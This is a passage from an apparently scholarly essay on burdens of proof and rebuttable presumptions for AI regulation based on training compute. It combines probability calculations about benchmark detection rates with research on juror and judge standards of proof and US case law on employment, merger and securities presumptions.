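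That argument has less force against a rule that requires a developer to test its model and guard it against theft. Kaplow compares such decisions to medicine, where a doctor may sensibly give a cheap, safe treatment to a patient who will probably not benefit. Günther's objection would apply much more directly to a law that fined developers for having trained a dangerous model.

### The weak benchmark scores as a calculation

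In the earlier example of the developer with low benchmark scores, suppose a court that knew only how much compute the developer used would put the probability that the model has the capability at 0.7. The figures here are invented, and how often real tests detect such capabilities is a separate question.

First, suppose the developer's model tests negative on a fairly good test, which detects the capability in 80% of models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of models that don't. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 700 have the capability, and the test misses 140 of them. It correctly clears 270 of the other 300. So 140 of the 410 cleared models have the capability, and p is about 0.34.

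If the test detects the capability only half the time, the same calculation gives 350 out of 620, or about 0.56, so a model that passes is still more likely than not to have the capability.

A court could mistakenly give the compute no weight after rebuttal by treating it as relevant only through the presumption. Thayer's rule does not require this, since the basic fact stays in evidence. If the starting probability then falls to 0.3, a negative result on the weaker test lowers it to about 0.19.

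| Rule | Model stays covered if | Good test, p = 0.34 | Weak test, p = 0.56 | Weak test, compute ignored, p = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thayer, more likely than not | p is above 0.5 | Developer wins | Regulator wins | Developer wins |
| Morgan, more likely than not | p is 0.5 or more | Developer wins | Regulator wins | Developer wins |
| Morgan, clear and convincing (0.75) | p is 0.25 or more | Regulator wins | Regulator wins | Developer wins |
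| Cost rule, with M nine times F | p is above 0.1 | Regulator wins | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |

The first two rows are identical, as the tie result predicts. A negative result on the weak test divides the odds of danger by 1.8, and one on the good test divides them by 4.5. Ignoring the compute divides them by about 5.4, so in this example a developer would gain more by persuading the court to disregard compute than by passing the good test.

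Each threshold also implies a minimum detection rate for the test. If the starting probability that the model has the capability is 0.7 and the false alarm rate is 10%, a single negative result clears the model under the ordinary standard only if the test detects the capability more than about 61% of the time. The minimum detection rate is 87% under the clear and convincing standard and 96% under the cost rule.

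A developer could try to make up for a weak test by running several. Two negative results from the good test would bring p down to about 0.103, just short of satisfying the cost rule, but only if the tests miss models independently. *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of two security cameras pointing at the same spot. If one records a man who looks like the defendant, the other will too, so the second recording adds almost nothing. A second benchmark likewise adds little if the same team runs both with the same half-hearted prompting.

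In the example, if nobody knows whether the test detects the capability 50% or 80% of the time, p lies between 0.34 and 0.56. That range includes 0.5, so if the party with the burden must persuade at every value in the range, the first two rows of the table now give different results, with the developer winning under Thayer's rule and losing under Morgan's.

The calculation leaves out that a presumption legally overrides p until the developer meets its burden. If compute is weak evidence, p may be below 0.5 before the developer has submitted anything, and a court that followed p alone would then never apply the presumption.

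### Who should have to come forward

Economists have also asked which side should have to bring evidence. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat this as a question of cost. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. In their model, two parties dispute whether an event happened, and a single body of evidence would settle the matter. Both parties know what the evidence contains, and either can pay to present it.

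If the plaintiff has the burden, the plaintiff presents the evidence only when it shows that the event happened. The defendant never presents anything, because silence wins whenever the evidence is favourable and nothing helps when it is not. If the defendant has the burden, the roles reverse. The plaintiff should therefore have the burden when

(probability that the event happened) × (plaintiff's cost) < (probability that it did not) × (defendant's cost).

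In the paper's example, people obey the law 90% of the time and the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. The plaintiff should still have the burden unless the facts already before the court are at least six times as likely if the defendant broke the law as if the defendant obeyed it.

If the starting probability is 0.7, the regulator should have to produce evidence first only if that would cost it less than about 43% of what it would cost the developer. That seems unlikely, since the developer has the model and the test records. If the starting probability is 0.3, the regulator should go first unless its costs are more than about 2.3 times the developer's. A weak proxy can still justify putting the burden of production on developers, but the justification then rests almost entirely on their better access to evidence.

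Hay and Spier also show that this choice is separate from the standard of proof. Suppose the court knows that the defendant has decisive evidence, and that the defendant expects to lose if nobody presents any. The court can then infer from the defendant's silence that the evidence is unfavourable, whether the standard is 1% or 99%. By the same logic, a regulator could reasonably hold it against a developer if the developer withheld its model's test results.

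Their model also suggests a reason to rely on developers for evidence instead of having an agency test every AI model. An agency that does not know what the evidence contains has to gather it in every case, whereas a developer comes forward only when the evidence is favorable. If 70 of 100 AI models had the capability, an agency would have to test all 100, but only the developers of the other 30 would have a case to present.

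The assumptions fit AI badly in one important respect. Hay and Spier assume that the court sees all of the evidence or none of it, because if one side presents it selectively, the other will supply the rest. A regulator without access to the developer's records cannot supply the rest, so the developer can meet its burden with its three best results and leave out the other twenty. The model would fit better if the regulator had a right to demand the full test records.

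### Behaviour before any dispute

In Hay and Spier's simplest case, which side bears the burden doesn't affect how carefully people behave, because the evidence is decisive and careless defendants lose either way. When evidence is imperfect, who bears the burden can change what people do long before a dispute.

In *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000) model a person who may or may not take care on someone else's behalf and may later face a lawsuit. In their model, a presumption determines how much weight the court gives each side's evidence. If it strongly favours defendants, nobody sues, but defendants shirk. If it strongly favours plaintiffs, defendants take care, but plaintiffs sue often. In between, some defendants shirk and some plaintiffs sue.

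Bernardo and colleagues find that whether the best presumption is strong or moderate depends on how much society gains from effort, the cost of filing suit, and how much more easily a diligent defendant can mount a defence than one who shirked. The last factor causes the most difficulty for AI, because if a careful developer and a careless one can submit equally good benchmark scores, a strong presumption gives neither much reason to be careful. Better tests would make rebuttals more accurate and strengthen the case for a strong presumption.

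Kaplow weighs deterrence against what he calls chilling, the loss of harmless activity when people fear a mistaken finding against them. People act only if the benefit exceeds the expected sanction, which is the chance of attracting scrutiny, times the chance of losing the case, times the penalty. Requiring less evidence raises the expected sanction for harmful and harmless acts alike. The best evidence threshold depends on how many acts of each kind a small change in the threshold would prevent, and on what those acts are worth. It depends almost not at all on whether the defendant is more likely than not to have done wrong.

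A presumption of dangerous capability falls partly under this analysis and partly under Kaplow's analysis of licensing. It determines which precautions a developer must take from now on, but developers also anticipate it. Some may take more care in training, while others may abandon a useful model or keep it just below the compute threshold. Kaplow says that the optimal evidence threshold in such mixed cases balances both sets of effects, so the cost rule's figure of 0.1 could be too low if many developers gave up harmless projects.

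Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, concludes that when a dispute is about how one party behaved, putting the burden of proof on the other party gives the first the strongest incentive to behave well. If an AI law presumed that a developer had been careless, this would be a reason to leave the burden on the regulator. It is a weaker reason when the law presumes only that a model has a certain capability, because a developer can train a very capable model without being careless, and the law may be meant to make developers take precautions rather than stop training such models.

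*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) finds that the ordinary civil standard, without a special burden, can lead people to take the right amount of care even if the parties distort the evidence. But the same rules can also produce a bad equilibrium, and telling courts who has the burden helps to avoid it. Hay and Spier make the related point that assigning the burden in advance tells both parties what the court will conclude if neither presents evidence.

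### How much evidence there is

A court might arrive at p = 0.34 after one cheap test, or after months of work by several laboratories with mixed results. Dale Nance's *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) argues that courts should care about this difference. Following the economist John Maynard Keynes, Nance distinguishes the balance of the evidence (how far it favours one side) from its weight (how much of it there is). Doubling the evidence on both sides doubles its weight but leaves the balance unchanged.

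Nance argues that a decision should rest on reasonably complete evidence, meaning the evidence one would expect from a conscientious investigation. According to Choice's 2016 review of his book, the factfinder judges the balance of the evidence and the court manages its weight. An AI regulator who applied this view could reject a few benchmark scores as incomplete before asking how persuasive they were, because a conscientious developer would have tested more thoroughly. This would be a demanding burden of production, and it could give even a Thayer presumption considerable force.

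Others think that a probability can already reflect missing evidence. *Legal Probabilism* reports proposals to lower the probability of liability when the evidence is one-sided or incomplete. If the developer should have supplied the missing evidence, the same reasoning would raise p. The two approaches often lead to the same result, but a completeness requirement is easier to write into a regulation because officials can list the tests they expect.

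### Whether legal proof is about probability at all

Many scholars reject the idea that proof means exceeding a probability. In their best-known example, a bus hits a woman in a town where one company, Blue Bus, owns 80% of the buses, and there is no other evidence about whose bus it was. The probability that it belonged to Blue Bus is 0.8, well over the civil threshold of 0.5, yet most people feel that she should not win a lawsuit against the company on that figure alone. In a more extreme, criminal version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and a prosecutor charges one of the 100 at random. The probability that this prisoner is guilty is 0.99.

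A regulator that relies on compute alone is in a similar position. It can say that 70% of models trained with this much compute have the capability, but it has no evidence about this particular model. With the weak test, p was 0.56, and the regulator won under Thayer's rule only because of that statistic. A court that shared the intuition about the bus would probably find for the developer. Under Morgan's rule, the intuition would not help the developer, because the regulator would not have to prove anything. If the critics are right, the choice between Thayer and Morgan matters more than the tie result suggests.

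One reply from defenders of the probabilistic view is that the evidence in the bus case is suspiciously thin, and that a court should lower its estimate because the plaintiff could have looked for more. This reply helps the developer less, because the developer may be the reason the regulator has nothing better. Another reply is that any case belongs to many groups with different statistics. For example, a model above the compute threshold might also belong to a group trained only on protein data, in which the capability was rare. This gives the developer a sensible way to rebut the presumption, although critics point out that the choice of group is a problem for every kind of evidence, including eyewitness testimony. A few defenders say that the intuition is a bias, since eyewitnesses are often less reliable than good statistics.

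A presumption also changes the problem. No law requires a court to find against the company with the most buses, but a compute presumption requires the decision-maker to act on a statistic and gives the developer a chance to bring evidence about its own model. Relying on a statistic alone becomes a problem again only when the presumption no longer applies and the regulator has no other evidence.

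Another objection concerns facts that have several parts. Suppose a law covers models that can help to build a weapon and whose safeguards are easy to remove. If the parts are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the probability of both is 0.49. A court would find each part proved if it considered them separately, but not if it considered them together. One reply is that the court should compare specific accounts of the facts. The account in which both parts are true has a probability of 0.49, while the next most probable accounts, in which only one part is true, have 0.21 each. Critics answer that the real alternative is that at least one part is false, which has a probability of 0.51. Drafters of a presumption can avoid this argument by stating whether the developer must disprove the combination or one named part of it.

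Tribe objected more broadly in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that mathematical methods conflict with other values of a trial and that people exaggerate their usefulness. He feared that jurors who worked from formulas would come to see their task as mechanical. That worry applies less to a specialist regulator that classifies AI models by their training compute and test scores. Even a regulator that never calculates p can use the probability and cost models to check whether its rules match how bad it considers each kind of error. For instance, a regulator that thought missing a dangerous model was far worse than classifying one needlessly would have no good reason to exempt a model because it passed a test that misses half of what it looks for.

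## Experiments on how judges and jurors apply standards of proof

In probability models, "more likely than not" means a probability above 0.5, and "clear and convincing" means about 0.75. Researchers have tested whether people use the standards this way by asking them what probability each standard requires and by giving them the same case with different instructions.

### Putting numbers on the words

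*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) compared about 350 American trial judges, who answered a postal survey, with 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students. The jurors and students had just listened to a recorded homicide trial and deliberated in groups. The median judge put the ordinary civil standard at 54%, compared with 75% for the median juror and 74% for the median student. The medians for "beyond a reasonable doubt" were much closer, at 88% for judges, 86% for jurors and 91% for students. The gap between the civil and criminal standards was therefore 34 points for judges but only 11 for jurors.

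The judges had instead expected a jury to put the civil standard at 55% (their median guess). More than 90% of them opposed basing verdicts on numerical estimates, partly because they thought jurors already understood the wording of the standards. Bradley Saxton later surveyed Wyoming jurors after real trials. Of the 68 who had sat in civil cases, 38% were "pretty sure" or "very sure" that the plaintiff had to prove the claim beyond a reasonable doubt, according to Schwartz and Seaman's (2013) review of this research in *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*.

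Judges disagree about how much certainty "clear and convincing" evidence requires. In the early 1980s C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed all federal judges, and those who replied put preponderance of the evidence at 55% on average, clear and convincing evidence at 75%, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90%. Schwartz and Seaman report that 111 of 170 judges in the survey put the middle standard between 70% and 80%, 31 put it lower and 28 put it higher. If a developer had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its model lacked a capability, a judge who read the standard as 60% would accept up to a 40% probability that the model had it, while a judge who read it as 90% would accept no more than 10%.

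These disagreements usually stay hidden because nobody has to state a number. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (Seltzer, Canan and colleagues, 2016) describes an exception in which the District of Columbia Court of Appeals voted two to one to reverse a guilty finding, because it rested on a certainty level of "seven or eight" and the only evidence was eyewitness testimony. The majority relied partly on Simon and Mahan's survey, in which judges had put the criminal standard higher.

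### Changing the instruction

In 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether the wording of a standard of proof affects verdicts. They gave psychology students a summary of a civil trial, in two experiments with 198 and 220 usable participants. Some students received a conventional legal definition of one of the three standards, and others received a definition stated as a percentage. Students given percentages found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose, as the law intends. Among students given legal definitions, the differences were too small to rule out chance. A later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports the same pattern and adds that combining a legal definition with a number also had the intended effect.

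An experiment that divides a couple of hundred students among several instructions could easily miss a modest effect, and a larger experiment did find one. Schwartz and Seaman used a real rebuttable presumption, American law's presumption that a patent is valid. In *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a challenger must prove a patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence. The researchers recruited 500 people online to read a page or so about a disputed golf-ball patent, based on a real case in which two juries had reached opposite verdicts. All participants read that the law presumed the patent valid, and only the standard of proof in their instructions varied.

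| Instruction | Share who found the patent invalid |
|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | 27.1% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 38.3% |
| Clear and convincing, plus a sentence saying the burden is easier to meet when the patent office had not considered the evidence | 43.6% |

The choice between the two standards changed about one verdict in nine, and would presumably change fewer in a case that was less close. The third result surprised the researchers, who had expected it to fall between the other two. In *i4i*, the Supreme Court had suggested telling juries about new evidence but insisted that the standard stayed the same. In the experiment, adding one sentence about new evidence raised the rate of invalidity verdicts by 16 percentage points, to a rate statistically indistinguishable from the one under the lower standard that the Court had rejected.

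In the early 1970s, the Jury Project at the London School of Economics also found that a standard's wording can affect verdicts more than its name. The project played mock juries a recording of a rape trial. Juries convicted slightly less often when the judge asked for proof beyond reasonable doubt than when the judge asked only whether guilt was more likely than not. They convicted much less often when the judge told them to "feel sure and certain", which was meant to express the same criminal standard as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

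Other evidence gives less reason to think that the choice of standard affects outcomes. Schwartz and Seaman's pilot study of 150 new law students found no effect, possibly because it was too small. They also discuss a comparison of real patent trials. Challengers with new evidence won 32% of the time from 1966 to 1982, when some courts applied the lower standard, and 34% of the time from 2008 to 2010, under the higher one. That comparison is weak because juries had replaced judges in most patent trials by the later period, and because a change in the standard also changes which cases settle.

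Allen (2025), in *Larry Laudan, the Pursuit of Truth, and the Meaninglessness of Burdens*, goes further and argues that nobody can know what effect an instruction on the burden of persuasion will have. The experiments support the milder conclusion that a stricter standard, if it has any effect, tends to make the party with the burden lose more often. The size of the effect, however, is hard to predict and can depend on a sentence that the drafters thought unimportant.

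In every version of Schwartz and Seaman's experiment, the challenger had the burden of persuasion. The results therefore show the effect of changing the standard of proof, but not of shifting the burden to the other side, so they do not settle the argument between Thayer and Morgan.

### What people demand before they act

Asking people for a threshold shows what they think the rule is, so to find the threshold they apply, researchers have to compare beliefs with decisions. In one method, researchers ask some participants only how probable the claim is and others only for a verdict. If 40% of the second group find for the claimant, the researchers treat as the threshold the probability rating that 40% of the first group reached or exceeded.

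In *Loss Aversion, Omission Bias, and the Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Zamir and Ritov (2012) estimated that Israeli trial lawyers who read about a disputed loan applied a standard of proof of about 70%, although Israeli law requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. They attribute the gap to omission bias, the tendency to prefer a mistake caused by inaction to one caused by action.

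Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, found a gap in the opposite direction. Swiss civil courts, like German ones, require the judge to be convinced, with no serious doubt left. Schweizer surveyed 160 judges and judicial clerks in Berne and Zurich, and their median answer put this standard at 91%. However, when asked to pick its correct definition from a list of three, a quarter of them chose the definition of a lower standard. He also asked the judges and clerks, and 247 members of the German public, to decide a lender's suit for repayment of 20,000 francs. The lender had an even chance of winning when the decision-maker was 63% sure that the lender's story was true. The judges and clerks did not differ detectably from the public.

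The Swiss standard is formally far stricter than the Israeli one, yet its estimated threshold is slightly lower. The two studies used different methods, so the order means little, but both thresholds are clearly above 50%.

Kaplow's range of close cases, in which the side with the burden loses, was only 45% to 55%. If decision-makers demand 70% certainty from whichever side has the burden, the range widens to 30% to 70%. The table applies several such ranges to the invented figures from the earlier example. In that example, p, the probability that the model has the capability, was 0.34 if the model passed a fairly good test and 0.56 if it passed a weak one.

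| Certainty demanded | Range of p in which the burden decides | Good test, p = 0.34 | Weak test, p = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% (the legal rule) | Only 0.5 | Developer wins | Regulator wins |
| 63% (Schweizer) | 0.37 to 0.63 | Developer wins | Side with the burden loses |
| 70% (Zamir and Ritov) | 0.30 to 0.70 | Side with the burden loses | Side with the burden loses |
| 75% (Simon and Mahan's median juror) | 0.25 to 0.75 | Side with the burden loses | Side with the burden loses |

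The high threshold may apply to whoever asks the court to act, rather than to whoever has the burden, as the table assumes. In an ordinary lawsuit the claimant does both, so either could explain why claimants need more than 50%. Schweizer gave some participants a version in which the alleged borrower sued, asking the court to declare that nothing was owed. The borrower had an even chance of winning only when the decision-maker was 86% sure of the borrower's story. Few participants granted the declaration, so the estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 100%). Still, in both versions the person asking the court to act needed well over 50%.

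If reluctance to act is the main cause, an AI law's default may matter as much as its burden of proof. When duties apply automatically above a compute threshold and the developer has to ask to be released from them, a hesitant official will leave the duties in place. But if the duties apply only after an official designates the model, hesitation helps the developer, even if the statute puts the burden of persuasion on the developer.

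The kind of evidence also affects people's decisions. *Seeing is Believing* (Zamir, Ritov and Teichman, 2014) reports four experiments that controlled for the usual explanations and still found people reluctant to impose liability on the basis of inference. In seven further experiments, reported in *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* (Zamir, Harlev and Ritov), people were less reluctant when the decision conferred a benefit. As the Blue Bus example suggested, the same reluctance could count against a regulator whose only evidence is a model's training compute.

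### From mock jurors to regulators

Most of these studies gave lay people or students a short account of a crime or a private dispute and asked for a decision within the hour. A developer's rebuttal would usually go to specialist officials, who can spend months on a technical file, ask for more tests and consult colleagues. They normally have to give written reasons, which a court may review.

Expertise probably helps people understand what a standard of proof means. More than half of Simon and Mahan's judges put the civil standard at exactly 55%, while the jurors' answers were scattered from below 50% to 100%. But experts may not apply the standard they describe. In the Swiss results, trained judges put the standard at 91% but decided much as the public did.

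Less is known about the effect of written reasons. In *Diverging Decisions*, Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) noted how little earlier research there was. They compared ordinary verdicts with ones that required reasons, using two samples of mock jurors (267 and 292 people) who considered an alleged defamation. An official whose decision a company's lawyers will attack has a stronger motive to be careful than a mock juror, but might also find it safer to demand another test than to decide.

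The stakes in AI risk also differ from those in an ordinary civil case. Schweizer asked people at a seminar for Swiss court staff to imagine spending 100,000 francs to prevent the possible outcomes of a loan case. Of the 47 who followed the instructions, 34 split the money equally between preventing a wrongful order to pay and preventing a wrongful refusal, which implies a proof threshold of 50%. Few people would split it equally between preventing regulators from missing a dangerous AI model and preventing them from burdening a harmless one.

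Some evidence suggests that judges and jurors require more certainty when the stakes are higher, even when the legal standard is the same. In Simon and Mahan's study, the median juror wanted 95% certainty to convict for murder but 75% for petty larceny, while the median judge wanted 92% and 87%, respectively. Officials applying a single AI statute might likewise require stronger proof from a developer when they fear a catastrophe than when they expect a minor harm, without saying that they apply two standards.

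### "Sufficiently substantiated"

Legislators do not always choose one of the named standards of proof. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires a developer's arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated". An official could read that as a burden of production, which a developer meets by providing real evidence for each claim, or as a burden of persuasion set at any level of certainty.

McCauliff's survey included a similar phrase, "substantial evidence", which American courts use when they review an agency's findings. The 162 judges who assigned it a percentage gave answers from 10% to 100%, with an average of 49%. Some judges objected that a standard of review did not belong on the same scale as a burden of proof, which may explain part of the spread. But the judges were experienced, and the Supreme Court had defined the phrase decades earlier. Officials interpreting a new phrase without case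 law are unlikely to agree more closely.

Guidelines and the first few decisions will probably give such a phrase its practical meaning. Schwartz and Seaman's added sentence shows how much such guidance can matter. A guideline saying that developers can meet the burden "more easily" when they submit new test results might lower the standard considerably, even if it also said that the standard had not changed.

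Kagehiro and Stanton's results suggest stating the rule's standard of proof as a number. But nobody can check an official's degree of belief, and an official who has already decided to release a model can write down whatever percentage the rule requires. A number that describes the evidence is easier to check. A regulator could publish a minimum detection rate for tests, calculated as in the earlier example, and a developer or a court could then verify whether a test met it.

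## How rebuttals have fared in American courts and agencies

In real disputes, a presumption can affect which cases the parties fight, what evidence they gather and when they settle. Experiments that give people a case to decide don't show these effects. American employers, merging companies, stock issuers, coal operators and pesticide makers have had to rebut presumptions, and in each field lawyers have argued over how much a rebuttal requires.

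### Employment discrimination

Job applicants who suspect that an employer rejected them because of their race or sex rarely have direct proof of the motive. Since 1973, the Supreme Court has let them begin by showing that they belong to a protected group, that they applied for a job they were qualified for, and that the employer turned them down and kept looking. From these basic facts, a court presumes that the employer discriminated.

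The Texas Department of Community Affairs passed over Joyce Burdine for promotion and later dismissed her. An appeals court required the department to prove that it had lawful reasons. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The employer only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason, stated clearly enough for the employee to contest it, and does not have to persuade the court that this was the real reason.

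In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court considered what happens when a judge disbelieves an employer's stated reason for dismissing someone. Melvin Hicks, who was Black, was a shift commander at a halfway house run by the state of Missouri. He kept his post when officials replaced much of the management in January 1984, after an investigation the previous year. Within months, his new superiors suspended, demoted and dismissed him, citing repeated and serious rule violations. The trial judge did not believe them, because they had punished no other supervisor for subordinates' mistakes and had overlooked worse conduct by Hicks's colleagues. But the judge was not convinced that the real motive was race and thought it might have been personal dislike.

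The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the employer's false reason had still ended the presumption. The judge could infer discrimination from the falsehood but did not have to. Justice Souter objected in dissent that an employer whose witnesses lie would be better off than one that offers no explanation. The majority answered that rejecting the employer's explanation does not establish the plaintiff's.

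Hicks was in a better position than the plaintiff in *McIver*, whose basic facts could not support a finding once the presumption was gone. In 2000, the Court confirmed that an employee's basic facts, together with disbelief of the employer's reason, will usually let a jury find discrimination. The presumption by itself wins a case only when the employer offers no reason, and an employer with a lawyer will almost always offer one. In practice, the presumption mainly makes the employer commit to a specific reason, which the employee can test against the employer's records.

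Under an AI rule of this kind, a developer could end the presumption by producing evidence, for example, that it had filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. The regulator would then have a specific claim to investigate, but this would help only if the regulator could inspect the data.

*Burdine* and *Hicks* establish how the rule works, but not how often employers give false reasons. Most discrimination claims settle or fail before trial, so reported decisions are an unusual sample.

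### A heavier burden of production in merger cases

Courts can also make a burden of production harder to meet without moving the burden of persuasion. Since a 1963 Supreme Court decision, courts have presumed that a merger will harm competition if it gives the combined company too large a share of a concentrated market. In *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), the Justice Department relied on this presumption to try to stop Tampella from buying a rival maker of underground drilling rigs. The department argued that the companies could rebut the presumption only by showing clearly that new competitors would enter the market quickly and effectively.

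The appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Clarence Thomas, refused to require that much, because doing so would have come close to shifting the burden of persuasion to the companies, which could use any evidence that the market shares were misleading. The evidence showed that customers were sophisticated and sought several bids, and that manufacturers sold so few rigs each year that a few contracts could greatly change their market shares. The court ruled against the government but added that the more compelling the government's initial case is, the more evidence the companies need to rebut it.

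The probability model gives the same result. In the earlier example, a negative result on a fairly good test lowered the probability of a dangerous capability from 0.7 to 0.34. If the starting probability were 0.95 for a model trained with a hundred times the threshold compute, the same negative result would lower it to about 0.81. An AI statute could account for this by requiring more tests the further a model's training compute exceeds the threshold.

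The decision doesn't show how often merging companies win. Enforcers pick which mergers to challenge, and companies often abandon a deal when they expect to lose.

### Securities fraud and the reliance presumption

Securities law provides better numbers on rebuttals. An investor who sues a company for fraud must normally show that they relied on its false statement when they bought or sold shares. Thousands of investors cannot each prove this in a single lawsuit. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court therefore allowed courts to presume reliance (the *Basic* presumption) when a company made an important misstatement in public, its shares traded in an efficient market, and the investors traded before the truth came out. The theory is that the market price reflected the misstatement and investors rely on the price.

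The presumption matters most at class certification, when a judge decides whether the investors can sue together. If they can, the company faces potentially ruinous liability and heavy pressure to settle. In *Halliburton II* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to abolish the presumption but let companies rebut it at this stage by showing that the misstatement had not affected the share price.

Few companies had managed a rebuttal before then. *Halliburton II at Four* (Weingarten, 2020) cites a count of six successful rebuttals in the thousands of cases since *Basic*. It also compares certification decisions from the four years before *Halliburton II* with those from the four years after.

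| | Four years before | Four years after |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 64 | 74 |
| Class certified in full | 54.7% | 77.0% |
| Class certified in part | 23.4% | 10.8% |
| Certification denied | 21.9% | 12.2% |

Companies did worse after they gained the new right, but the table shows little about rebuttal, because in 13 of the 14 earlier denials the investors had failed to establish the basic facts and the company had nothing to rebut. The number of full rebuttals rose from one to two. Companies contested the effect on the share price in 31 of the later cases, and courts still certified the class in full in 25 of those.

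The companies' rebuttals often failed partly because of what they had to disprove. A lie can keep a share price from falling without raising it, so courts looked mainly at the day the truth emerged. Investors chose days on which the price had fallen, and courts often would not let the company argue at this stage that something else had caused the fall. Weingarten thinks this defeated most of the attempted rebuttals. An AI developer would face a similar difficulty if a regulator could choose the test on which the developer's model had done worst and postpone any dispute about that test.

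Courts also disagreed about which burden defendants had to meet to rebut the presumption. In a case against Best Buy, one appeals court required the company only to produce evidence. Another appeals court required Barclays to persuade the court, reasoning that the presumption would otherwise have little value. Weingarten sorted the decisions by the burden the courts applied.

| Burden on the company | Class certified in full | Certified in part | Denied |
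|---|---|---|---|
| Production and persuasion | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Production only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unclear | 11 | 3 | 1 |

The pattern is as expected, but two cases are far too few to establish it. The appeals court called Best Buy's evidence "overwhelming", so the company would probably have won under either rule. This table also contains four denials, whereas Weingarten's main count has only two among cases where companies contested the price effect. Later appeals may explain the difference.

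### The dispute in *Goldman Sachs*

The Supreme Court considered the defendant's burden in *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). Goldman had made general statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first". Pension funds alleged that these statements had kept its share price too high until investors learned of its conflicts of interest. Goldman argued that, under Rule 301, it only had to produce evidence that the statements had not affected the price.

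The justices ruled six to three that Goldman bore the burden of persuasion, on the ordinary "more likely than not" standard. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that *Basic* had already settled the matter by requiring a "showing that severs the link" between the misstatement and the price. Producing some relevant evidence would rarely do that. The majority also argued that Goldman's reading would undo *Halliburton II*, which did not require investors to prove the effect on the price directly. A company could almost always find some evidence against such an effect, even if only that its own statement was vague, and the investors would then have to prove the effect.

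Justice Gorsuch, writing for the dissenters, relied on *Burdine* and *Hicks*. He argued that a true presumption shifts only the burden of production. Because reliance is part of the investors' case, they should bear the burden of proving it throughout. Even if the presumption disappeared, he added, a court could still infer reliance from the basic facts. Gorsuch thought the majority had based a new rule on one clause in *Basic*, an opinion that had cited Rule 301 and followed its usual order.

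The majority added that its ruling would probably make little difference in practice, because both sides usually submit expert evidence and the burden matters only when the judge finds that evidence exactly balanced. The Supreme Court has said this should rarely happen. Gorsuch called this a "curious disavowal" after the majority had gone to such trouble to move the burden. He wrote that close cases may be rare, but that the burden exists to resolve them.

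The majority's remark is also hard to reconcile with its own argument that a burden of production would defeat the presumption in almost every case. Both claims can be true if investors usually have experts who can prove the effect without the presumption. An AI regulator with no tests of its own would lack such proof, so the choice of burden could decide many of its cases that were not close.

Practitioners had acted as if the choice of burden mattered. *The Securities Fraud Class Action After Goldman Sachs* (2022) describes such procedural details as often decisive, and Goldman's lawyer had told the Supreme Court that rebuttal had proved "effectively impossible".

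Goldman eventually won even though it bore the burden of persuasion. The justices had also told the lower court to consider how general the bank's statements were, since specific bad news is less likely to correct a vague assurance. In 2023, the appeals court found too great a mismatch between the bank's statements and the bad news, and it ended the class action. The ruling on what evidence counted had helped Goldman enough to outweigh the harm from the ruling on the burden.

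### Counting rebuttals since *Goldman*

The consultancy Fideres' *Investors Lawsuits Survive Court Challenges at Pre-2021 Rates* covers 126 motions for class certification. Companies disputed that their alleged misstatements had affected the share price in 32% of cases before the Supreme Court's 2021 Goldman decision, and in 75% in the year to June 2025. Among the contested motions that courts decided, investors won full certification 86% of the time in the year before the decision. That figure fell to 63% in the year after Goldman's final victory, then rose to 88%.

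The last figure does not prove that rebuttal had become harder. Fideres left out cases that settled during certification. Investors' lawyers may also have stopped bringing cases that rested on vague statements, and companies may have begun to raise weak arguments routinely. Either change would raise the certification rate even if judges treated evidence the same way as before.

Other surveys show which rebuttals work. Brattle Group's *When Traditional Event Study Is Not Sufficient to Rebut the Basic Presumption* (2024) found four court opinions in which event studies had succeeded and 14 in which they had failed. An event study statistically compares a share's movement on a particular day with the movement expected given the wider market. Roper, Maloney and colleagues, also at Brattle, examined 18 certification orders from 2025. Companies contested the price effect in 11 cases and succeeded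 in three, each time for only some of the alleged misstatements. All three successes relied on a mismatch like Goldman's. Judges found the other economic analyses unpersuasive or left them for trial.

The law firm Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025) identified at least two other cases since Goldman's victory in which the argument defeated certification, and six in which it narrowed the class. In both cases where it defeated certification, the judges gave weight to the fact that market analysts had not reported on the alleged misstatements. According to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Denies Class Certification, Holding Defendants Rebutted Basic Presumption* (2026), a federal judge in California refused in April 2026 to certify a class of investors in a battery company because the company had proved that its alleged misstatement did not affect the share price.

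Companies can carry the burden of persuasion, but they seldom do so completely. Judges have more readily accepted a simple reason why the presumption does not fit the case than a contested statistical model. An AI developer might likewise do better with evidence that it trained its model only on weather data than with a disputed estimate of how much its benchmarks miss.

Certification rates can also mislead because companies win for reasons unrelated to the presumption. Boeing was one of the three partial successes of 2025. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that an appeals court later overturned the rest of the certification because the investors and the trial judge had not met general standards for class actions.

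### Black lung claims

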